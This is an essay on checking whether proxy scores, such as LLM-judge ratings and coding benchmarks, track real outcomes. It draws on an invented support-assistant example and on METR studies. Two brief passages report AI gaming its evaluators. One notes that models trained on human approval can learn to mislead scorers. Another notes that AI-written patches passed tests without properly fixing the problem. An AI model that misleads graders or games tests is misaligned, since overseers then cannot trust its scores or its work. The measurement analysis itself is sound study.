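# Proxy metrics and real outcomes: how to check that a score still measures what matters

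## Proxy scores, real outcomes and what validity means

A proxy is a score that people use in place of an outcome that is harder to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, governments use GDP for welfare, and universities use citation counts for research quality. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, opens with these examples and adds step counts as a proxy for health. Developers of AI systems rely heavily on proxies. Finding out whether a change to a language model helps its users can take weeks, so developers run a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking them) or have a second model grade the outputs, and get a score the same afternoon. How closely such a score tracks the outcome is an empirical question, and designers of educational and psychological tests worked out most of the vocabulary for it decades ago.

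### A support assistant and its judge

The company and numbers in this example are invented. The company runs a support assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions about bills, deliveries and accounts, and wants it to solve customers' problems. Thirty days after a conversation, a member of staff calls the customer, checks the account and gives a follow-up score from 0 to 100 for how well the assistant solved the problem. Follow-ups are expensive and slow, so the company does few of them. For everyday work it uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. The judge uses the conversation and a written marking guide to produce a score from 0 to 100 within seconds.

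The judge's score is the proxy, and the follow-up score is the ground truth, meaning the best available measurement of the outcome. That measurement is imperfect because some customers misremember, some don't answer the phone, and two staff members may mark the same case differently, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with it.

Once the company starts using the judge's score to improve the assistant, it has an optimiser. An optimiser is anything that changes or selects outputs to raise the proxy, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. It could be a training algorithm that rewards high-scoring answers, a program that drafts eight answers and sends the one with the highest score, or a team that rewrites the assistant's instructions every week and keeps whichever version scores best.

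### Correlation

The usual first check is to collect some cases that have both scores and see how closely the two go together. A correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the two scores rise together perfectly, at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises, and near 0 high scores on one do not go with either high or low scores on the other. Five of the company's answers are enough to show the arithmetic, but far too few to give a reliable correlation.

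| Answer | Judge's score | Follow-up score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 65 |
| E | 90 | 70 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. For each answer, take the distance of the judge's score from the judge's average and multiply it by the distance of the follow-up score from its own average. Add up the products, then divide by the largest total that was possible given how widely each set of scores spreads:

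r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here the products add up to 1,150 and the squared distances to 1,000 and 1,580, which gives a Pearson correlation of about 0.91. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks (first, second, third and so on) instead of the scores. The five answers are in the same order in the judge's scores and in the follow-up, so Spearman's correlation is exactly 1.

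The gap between 0.91 and 1 comes from the bend in the data. Going from 50 to 60 on the judge's scale corresponds to a gain of thirty points in problems solved, while going from 80 to 90 corresponds to a gain of five. A company can ignore the bend if it only wants to know which answer is better, but not if it wants to know how large a gain in problems solved to expect from another ten points on the judge's scale.

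If the follow-up scores of D and E are swapped, Spearman's correlation drops to 0.9 and Pearson's to about 0.88, and most people would be satisfied with either value. But a program that sends only the top-scoring answer would now send the wrong one. A correlation summarizes agreement across all the cases, while the decision may depend on two of them.

### Reliability and validity

The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes reliability as the consistency of measurements over repetitions of the procedure. The judge has good reliability if it scores the same conversation 72 and then 71. With scores of 72 and then 40, its reliability would be poor, and the scores could not track anything closely. But a reliable score can still fail to measure what matters. If the judge awarded a point for every word, it would return the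 same score each time, even though a longer answer would not help a customer with a lost parcel.

The word-counter lacks validity. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of a score for a particular use. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the main American reference work on testing, the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other professional bodies. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give the scores and the actions they base on it, rather than to the test. On this view, the question "is the judge valid?" is incomplete unless it specifies a use, such as "for choosing between two sets of instructions".

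*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a rival account in which validity belongs to the instrument, for example because the quantity of interest causes the reading, as heat moves the mercury in a thermometer. This account has some merit, because if solving the customer's problem plays no part in producing the judge's score, any agreement between the two is a coincidence that might not last. Still, Freiesleben and Zezulka side with the view that validity belongs to the interpretation. That view is more useful for checking a proxy, because the same score can support one conclusion but not another.

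They also summarize what has to be checked as M ∧ A → I, or measurement plus assumptions implies inference. Suppose the judge's average rises from 70 to 74 after the company changes the assistant's instructions (M), and the company would like to conclude that more problems are getting solved (I). It has to assume (A) that the graded conversations resemble the live ones, that nobody altered the judge in between, and that a point from the judge means the same for the new style of answer as it did for the old. Each assumption needs its own evidence. If the evidence for one of them is poor, Freiesleben and Zezulka propose narrowing the conclusion. The company may be able to conclude only that the new answers follow the marking guide better.

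Four kinds of validity matter here. Content validity means that the measure covers the relevant cases, so a judge tested only on password resets has little of it. Criterion validity means that the score agrees with an independent standard that people already trust, which here could be the follow-up score. Predictive validity is criterion validity where the standard is a later outcome, here the state of the customer's problem after thirty days. Construct validity means that the score measures the abstract quality it is named for, such as "helpfulness", rather than something else.

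The last of these is the hardest to establish. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which can't. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is fair evidence that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning, which includes abilities the Olympiad doesn't test. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. For the company, "high judge scores go with high follow-up scores" is a modest claim that a few hundred follow-ups could support or refute. "The assistant is trustworthy" is a claim about a construct, so it needs more evidence than that.

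Messick names two ways a measure can miss its construct, and both can affect an LLM judge. The measure can be too narrow: the judge has access only to the text of the conversation, so it can't check whether the refund arrived. It can also be too broad and pick up differences unrelated to the construct, such as polish or a confident tone. He held that both threats are present in every assessment. He also thought that a single correlation coefficient could not establish validity, and he treated evidence about content and criteria as parts of one argument about what a score means. Salaudeen and colleagues treat the types of validity separately, which is more practical for a checklist.

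### Ranking, reading a level, training on the score

The company might use its judge in three ways. It might rank two versions of the assistant and pick the better one. It might read the score as an absolute level and release the assistant only if the score is high enough. Or it might train the assistant to increase the score.

If the judge's score always equals the follow-up score plus 15, three versions of the assistant with average follow-up scores of 50, 55 and 60 get 65, 70 and 75 from the judge. The order and the gaps between versions are right, since the 15 cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are both exactly 1. But if the company's rule is to release nothing with a follow-up score below 60, all three versions pass on the judge's scores when only the third should. Correlations can't reveal this error, because adding a constant to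 every score leaves them unchanged. Conversely, a judge that gave each of the five answers in the table a score of 53 would match their average follow-up score exactly but be useless for choosing among them.

Something close to the constant offset has happened with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers have long compared image-recognition systems. Sanmi Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019 and ran existing systems on it. Accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the order of the systems barely changed. The old scores had therefore been a good guide for choosing a system, even though they greatly overstated the accuracy to expect on new photographs. Koyejo cautions that this shows only that an order can survive a new and harder sample of the same kind of test, and that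 the order can break when some developers have trained towards the test more than others.

He also thinks the two uses differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A team that misreads a direction usually loses one of its own training cycles. When a system passes a threshold it should have failed, the harm usually falls on users who had no part in the measurement. That is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before reading a level. The evidence is also of a different kind. For a ranking, the company needs to know that the judge and the follow-up rank the candidates in the same order. For a level, it needs to know what follow-up score corresponds to a judge's score of 75, and whether that holds for the customers it is about to serve. Freiesleben and Zezulka make a similar point about WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts. Researchers can use it to see whether their methods are improving,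 but a policymaker who picks a forecasting model by its score also needs that score to reflect the consequences of acting on the forecasts.

Training on the score requires different evidence. The company needs to know that raising the score, by the method it means to use, raises the outcome, and a correlation among existing answers does not show this. The judge with the constant offset would be a good target if its surplus stayed at 15 points, because whatever raised its score would raise the follow-up score by the same amount. But the company measured that surplus on the assistant's current answers, and training will produce different ones. If the 15 points are a bonus for sounding warm and sure, the assistant can gain more of them by sounding warmer and surer while the parcel is still lost.

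### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this worry is Goodhart's law, which began as a joking remark about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, tells the story in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person note on a central-banking blog. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets, and each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had had the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have strained them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the very measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure for control purposes. He calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation.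 In the same decade the American social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point about public statistics, that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people corrupt it. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana in which teaching contractors, who were to be paid according to test gains, taught pupils the answers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell arguably has precedence, and that people now use Goodhart's phrase so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", omits Goodhart's "tend to". It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, which is online as *‘Improving ratings’* (2009).

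Without those two words the law is too strong. In a small model of Neth's, happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter equally, so the true value of a situation is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, and neither x nor y can go below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimiser uses x alone as its proxy and maximises it, ending with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. True value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point was x = 3 and y = 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it was x = 2 and y = 2, even though the proxy and the final state are the same. In another of Neth's cases, one feature counts for twice as much as the other and takes no more resources, and an optimiser that uses that feature as its proxy also maximises true value. The company can therefore treat Goodhart's law as a hypothesis about its judge and test it against follow-up scores, provided that those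 scores are themselves a decent measure of whether customers got what they needed.

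## Choosing the real outcome and measuring its own noise

The support company used the thirty-day follow-up score as its ground truth, but it could also have counted customers who wrote in again within a month or closed their accounts within a year. The right choice depends on the decision the proxy serves, so it helps to write that decision down first. The company might write, "Every Friday we choose between two sets of instructions for the assistant. We want the set that leaves more customers with their problem solved thirty days later." That settles whose outcomes count and when to measure them. It also shows that the company needs to know which set is better rather than exactly how well each one does.

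It also helps to write down the reasoning that links the score to the outcome. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a claim follows directly from a measurement or only through an abstract quality. "Answers with high judge scores solve more problems" is a direct claim, and the company can check it in one step. "High judge scores show that the assistant is helpful, and helpful assistants keep customers" relies on the abstract quality of helpfulness, so the company needs evidence for both parts. A company that cares about keeping customers would do better to compare judge scores with account closures.

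Research on AI coding tools shows how much a verdict can depend on which outcome is measured. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed records from more than 700 software companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which teams closed tasks and major features showed no statistically significant change. This may be partly because the average wait between submitting a pull request and merging it grew by 49%. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports a similar pattern from researchers at MIT and Wharton. With agents that write code alongside the developer, lines of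 code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. A sensible rule is to consider the outcomes the team can measure before the decision is due and choose the one closest to that decision.

### Expert review, delayed outcomes and randomised trials

Most ground truth comes from one of three sources.

| Source | Cost | Delay | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Skilled time for every case | Hours or days | Experts disagree, and they don't see what happened afterwards |
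| Delayed outcome | Low if records exist, higher if staff must call people | As long as the outcome takes | People go missing, and unrelated events affect the result |
| Randomised trial | Usually the highest | Recruitment plus the outcome's own delay | Chance differences in small trials, and people who avoid one of the conditions |

An expert can read a support conversation today and say whether the advice was right. If the judge and the expert score the same conversations at the same time and agree, that is evidence of concurrent validity, which is agreement with another trusted assessment under the same conditions. But a refund can fail even when the advice was right. The thirty-day follow-up would catch that, though it would also pick up events unrelated to the assistant, such as a courier finding the parcel.

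In a randomised trial, the company would assign customers by chance to one of two versions of the assistant. Found parcels would then be about equally common in both groups, and the difference between the groups' averages would estimate the effect of the change. But each trial tests only one change, and trials can be expensive. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour. The programmers worked roughly 490 hours in total, so estimating one effect cost about $74,000 in pay alone.

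Surveys are much cheaper. METR (2026), the AI research nonprofit that ran that trial, considers them a flawed but useful complement to benchmarks and trials. It thinks their worst problem is that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

The company could combine sources, for example by having an expert review 300 conversations a month and following up with 60 of the same customers thirty days later. It could then compare the two results for those 60 customers to estimate how far it can trust expert reviews as a substitute for follow-ups.

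### Criterion contamination

A ground truth can agree with a proxy merely because the two share inputs, authors or an underlying model, and therefore some of the same errors. Psychologists call this criterion contamination.

The support company could cause it in several ways. A staff member might open the case file and see the judge's score of 85 before giving a follow-up score. The person who wrote the judge's marking guide might also train the staff, so that the judge and the staff both reward an apology in the first line whether or not it helps anyone. Or, to save money, the company might replace the staff with a second language model from the same family as the judge that also overrates long, polished answers.

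Suppose that real differences in how well problems were solved have a variance of 50 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and that differences in polish, unrelated to the outcome, also have a variance of 50. If both models add the two together, their scores correlate perfectly with each other, but each correlates with the real outcome at only 50 / √(100 × 50), or about 0.71. Collecting more cases would not expose the problem, because the two models would still agree.

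The best protection is a ground truth based on information the proxy never had, such as account records that show whether the refund arrived. If people do the scoring, the company can hide the judge's scores from them and have someone else write their instructions. Human scorers can still be fooled, because training a model on human approval can teach it to mislead them.

### How noise lowers a correlation

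Ordinary noise makes a good proxy look worse than it is, whereas contamination makes it look better. If each follow-up score is a true value plus a random error, the reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between cases. A reliability of 0.64 means that 64% of the variance comes from real differences and 36% from error.

On average, random errors add nothing to the sum of products on top of Pearson's formula, but they do increase the squared distances underneath, so the correlation shrinks. This is attenuation, and its size is:

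observed r = true r × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of ground truth)

Suppose the company finds a correlation of 0.48 between the judge's scores and the follow-up scores. The judge returns the same score whenever it grades the same conversation, so its reliability is 1. The reliability of the follow-up scores is 0.64. The true correlation is therefore:

0.48 / √(1 × 0.64) = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.60

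By the same formula, even a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.80 with these follow-up scores, so the company should compare its correlation of 0.48 with 0.80 rather than with 1.

If the reliability of the follow-ups could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75, the corrected correlation could be anywhere from 0.68 down to 0.55. A reliability estimate of 0.20 would give a corrected correlation of 1.07, which is impossible, so either the estimate or an assumption behind the formula would have to be wrong. The main assumption is that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. Contamination violates it, and correcting a contaminated correlation inflates a number that was already too high. The correction also doesn't remove the judge's consistent mistakes, such as rewarding length.

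### Estimating reliability from repeated ratings

The company can estimate reliability by having two staff members follow up the same hundred customers without seeing each other's scores. The correlation between their scores estimates the reliability of a single follow-up. This follows from the attenuation formula. Both staff members are measuring the same thing, so the true correlation is 1, and if their scores are equally noisy, the observed correlation is √(reliability × reliability), which equals the reliability.

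Reliability can also be calculated from the differences between each customer's two scores. Half the average squared difference is the variance of the error. If that is 144 and the variance of follow-up scores across customers is 400, the reliability is 1 − 144/400 = 0.64. This method counts it as error if one staff member is consistently harsher than the other, while a correlation ignores a constant difference. If each customer normally goes to whoever is free, differences in harshness add noise to the scores and should count.

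The reliability estimate depends on which step the company repeats. Two people who score the same notes from one phone call will agree about a customer who misremembered, because both are working from the same mistake. Two separate calls would reveal some of that error. Reliability estimated from shared notes will therefore usually be too high, and the corrected correlation too low.

Averaging several independent ratings of a case reduces the noise. With k ratings, the reliability becomes:

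k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.64, averaging two ratings raises it to 0.78 and averaging four raises it to 0.88. The observed correlation with the judge would rise from 0.48 to about 0.53 with two ratings and 0.56 with four. Two teams can therefore report different correlations for the same judge just because one used more raters.

### What maintainers made of AI-written code

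In March 2026, METR compared SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, with expert review. The benchmark has 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and an automatic grader runs tests on it. In real projects, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides what to merge.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and said whether they would merge each one or request changes, and why. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without telling them which patches came from people.

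The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47 human patches. This seems to be partly because reviewers differ about finishing touches. They rated about 85% of the patches as at least 80% of the way to something they could merge. Since proven patches get only 68%, it would be unfair to expect 100% from a model. METR therefore used 68% as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. The grader's scores needed no such adjustment, because all the human patches passed its tests. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard calculation puts it between about 55% and 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

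After the adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions, the grader's pass rates were still 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rates on average (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, so a single correction factor would not have worked even within this benchmark.

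METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would need.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by grader | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
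| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 comes second on the grader's results but ties for last on the maintainers'. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the tasks are similar in length and the horizons involve extrapolation, so the exact order deserves little weight. The reasons for rejection are still consistent with a gap between the two measures. GPT-5's patches were substantially weaker on code quality than those of the Anthropic models. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pass rates rose a lot, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, acceptance barely changed, while many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality.

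The maintainers' acceptance rate also seemed to improve more slowly than the grader's pass rate, by 9.6 points a year. This result is weak because its standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1.

Two features of the design let the grader influence the ground truth. The maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks on old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. A reviewer who knows that may look less carefully for bugs. For the main analysis, METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the grader. This guarantees agreement on those patches, and it exaggerates the gap in pass rates if the maintainers would have accepted some of them. METR checked this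 assumption on 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. It found one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch, and correcting for this rate made little difference.

METR's caveats are mostly about how to interpret the gap. The models had one attempt and couldn't revise after feedback, as human programmers normally can, so the study doesn't compare people and AI on equal terms. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models lack the ability to pass review. The work covers part of one benchmark, and much stronger models have come out since Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a point from co-author Joel Becker that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. An earlier METR check (2025) on harder tasks also found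 a gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of the patches they examined ready to merge. I think a large gap is well established for models of that period, though its size is specific to them.

### Felt speed and measured time

Users' own impressions are a tempting ground truth because they are easy to collect. Becker and colleagues tested them against measured time in a trial with 16 programmers, who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects involved. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one task into several.

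Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The 19% comes from a regression, which fits an equation to the data:

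log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and the percentage effect is e^β − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for how hard each task was. Simple averages would have given a slowdown of 34%, because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder.

The "measured" times were also self-reported, in logs the programmers kept of how long they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues checked the logs against screen recordings where they had them. On those tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the logs, so the programmers could apparently report how long a task took. But they could not compare that with how long it would have taken otherwise, which they had to do to judge whether AI sped them up. Their forecasts correlated quite well with the actual times, at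 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, but were still wrong about the direction of AI's effect.

This was a small group working on code they knew extremely well, with tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to all programmers. They may also have cared about more than time. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, the main AI code editor in the trial, and some said working with AI took less effort.

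METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because by then many programmers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, so it was no longer clear how long a task had taken.

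The follow-up therefore changed METR's view of the tools and its own method. In its February 2026 progress report, METR says that newer models seem to speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial is now unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside re-analysis, estimates a speedup of about 20% after allowing for the missing tasks and programmers, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each programmer works either with or without AI throughout, instead of switching between tasks. The second design would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but it would probably make more of them refuse to join.

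Self-reports have become more positive. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey can't show which is right.

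### How often benchmark designers argue for the link

Checks like these are expensive, and many benchmark designers do not attempt them. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and that count is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. A comparison with a more realistic setting, which comes closest to a check against the real outcome, appeared in 31.2%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

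The claim itself was often unclear. Most papers (78.2%) defined the quality they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Even a good benchmark can be used to support too broad a claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they want more justification when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

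The review is also a noisy measurement. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a version of kappa, a statistic for ratings in categories that is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. With that much disagreement about individual papers, the decimal in 53.4% isn't reliable, but "about half" seems safe for the conference papers Bean and colleagues covered. Their sample ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

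## Collecting paired data and computing the agreement

Checking a proxy against the real outcome requires a paired sample, which is a set of cases with both a proxy score and a ground-truth measurement. For the support company, these are conversations with both a judge's score and a follow-up score. Collecting the pairs can be harder than computing the agreement. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe software that Meta uses to check proxies across its products. They found that teams often hadn't recorded the proxy in advance, or kept it in a different data system from the outcome and had to work out which records matched. The company can avoid these problems by storing the judge's score, the judge's version and a conversation number on the day of each conversation.

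### Random and stratified samples

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. If the company has 10,000 conversations in a month and follows up 300 at random, the averages and correlations in the sample estimate those for the whole month without any adjustment. Customers who don't answer the phone can bias these estimates, because those who do answer may be happier or more patient. The company has judge scores for both groups, so it can at least check whether their scores are similar.

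A random sample contains few unusual cases. Suppose the judge scores 500 of the 10,000 conversations below 50, 2,500 from 50 to 70, and 7,000 above 70. Only about 15 of the 300 follow-ups would come from the lowest band. In a stratified sample, the company instead draws 100 conversations at random from each band. Each follow-up in the lowest band then stands for 5 conversations, each in the middle band for 25, and each in the top band for 70.

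Those numbers are the weights. If the assistant solved the problem in 20%, 50% and 80% of the sampled conversations in the three bands, the plain average is 50%, but the estimate for the month is:

(5 × 20% + 25 × 50% + 70 × 80%) / 100 = 69.5%

The company needs to use the same weights when it computes a correlation, because extra cases at both ends of the scale make an unweighted correlation too high. Sampling from a narrow band of scores usually has the opposite effect.

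Unequal weights also reduce precision. A common rough gauge is Kish's effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each case. Here it is 180, so the 300 follow-ups estimate the monthly average about as precisely as 180 random ones would. In exchange, the company has 100 low-scoring conversations to learn from instead of 15.

### Why a review queue misleads

Many companies already have expert-labelled cases from staff reviews of customer complaints and software flags. A queue of flagged cases is a biased paired sample, though, because it contains too many of the problems that the proxy can find and too few of those it misses.

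Say the assistant wrongly promises a refund in 300 of 10,000 conversations. The judge flags 200 conversations, and 60 of them contain a false promise. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 60 out of 300, or 20%. Staff review all 200 flagged conversations and a random 98 of the other 9,800. About two of those 98 will contain a false promise that the judge missed. So 62 of the 298 reviewed conversations contain a false promise, or 21%, compared with a true rate of 3%. In this sample, the judge appears to have caught 60 of the 62, or 97%.

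The company knows how it chose these cases, so it can correct for the choice. Each unflagged conversation in the review represents 100 unflagged conversations, which gives an estimate of 60 + 2 × 100 = 260 false promises. The estimated rate is therefore 2.6% and the sensitivity 23%, both close to the truth. But the correction depends on only two missed promises. If the 98 unflagged conversations in the review had happened to include five, the estimates would have been 5.6% and 11%.

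Meta ran into this problem when estimating how common scams were on a messaging platform. Darmon and colleagues tested three proxies, one based on scaled-up human review and two on LLM classifiers. They used the roughly 42,000 accounts, out of more than a million in scope, that had both expert and proxy labels. The expert labels came from a review queue with too much flagged content and too little harmless content.

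Experts found scams in 31.9% of cases in the labelled sample. Reweighting the sample to match the whole platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%. The first proxy agreed strongly with the experts in the unweighted sample, but its sensitivity after reweighting was 17.3%. The two LLM classifiers had sensitivities of 31.6% and 30.1%. Meta rejected all three and began work on a proxy that combines several signals.

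None of these figures is exact. Meta altered the numbers before publication to protect confidential data, though Darmon and colleagues say the relative sizes are intact. They also describe the 3.0% as the best available estimate, not ground truth. The estimate assumes that accounts with the same recorded features are equally likely to be scams whether or not they reached the queue. That would be false if, for example, users reported accounts for something in the messages that those features don't capture. The weights were also so uneven that the sample failed the check on effective sample size. The three sensitivities come from the same weights, so it is hard to know how bad the proxies were. The rejection still seems right, because the only good evidence for the first proxy was its agreement with experts inside the queue, and that agreement disappeared once the sample resembled the platform.

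### Which statistic to compute

The right statistic depends on how the company will use the score.

| Question | Statistic | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do the outcome and the score follow a straight line? | Pearson's correlation | A constant offset, and a few extreme cases can dominate it |
| Does the score put all the cases in the right order? | Spearman's correlation | The size of the gaps between cases |
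| How far do correctly ordered pairs outnumber wrongly ordered ones? | Kendall's tau | The size of the gaps between cases |
| Given two candidates, how often does the better one score higher? | Pairwise accuracy | How costly each wrong choice is |
| How often does a success score higher than a failure? | AUC | Whether the scores are right as probabilities |
| When the score is 80%, does the outcome happen 80% of the time? | Calibration error | Whether the score separates good cases from bad |

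Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy both come from comparing cases two at a time. The five answers in the first section make ten pairs. With the follow-up scores of D and E swapped, the judge orders nine pairs correctly and one wrongly, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.9 and Kendall's tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. When there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. AUC ("area under the curve") is pairwise accuracy for outcomes that either happen or don't. It uses only the pairs with one success and one failure, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

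Calibration error applies to scores that people read as probabilities. The usual version groups cases by predicted probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If the judge gives 100 conversations a 90% chance of success and 70 succeed, the gap is 20 points. If it gives another 300 a 60% chance and 180 succeed, the gap is zero. The calibration error across all 400 is therefore 5 points.

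A judge that gave every conversation the overall success rate would have no calibration error, but like the judge that scored every answer 53, it couldn't rank anything. A judge that orders the answers well but gives the wrong probabilities is easier to fix, because the company can relabel its scores, for example by reading every 90% as 70%. Darmon and colleagues prove that relabelling leaves AUC and the rank correlations unchanged if it keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't fix a judge that orders the answers badly.

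The choice of statistic can change which proxy looks best. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compares automatic scores with expert ratings for 60 translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. Of two automatic metrics, BERTScore has the higher Pearson's correlation with the ratings (0.75 versus 0.60), but COMET has the higher Spearman's correlation (0.51 versus 0.43). A few very good or very bad translations can produce a gap like the one between BERTScore's two correlations, because they can raise Pearson's even when the metric ranks the other translations poorly. With only 60 translations, the confidence intervals overlap, so neither metric is clearly better on either measure.

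*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared two marking guides for the same small LLM judge, a general one and a new one found by an automatic search that used examples with known outcomes. In a simulated shop where purchases earn a graded score, the judge ranked the outcomes slightly better with the new guide (a Spearman correlation of 0.410 against 0.370), but its scores were closer to the true ones with the general guide. In a customer service simulation, the difference in overall agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). Quinn and colleagues therefore put most weight on the false-pass rate, the share of failed conversations that the judge passes, which was 17.3% with the general guide and 11.5% with the new one.

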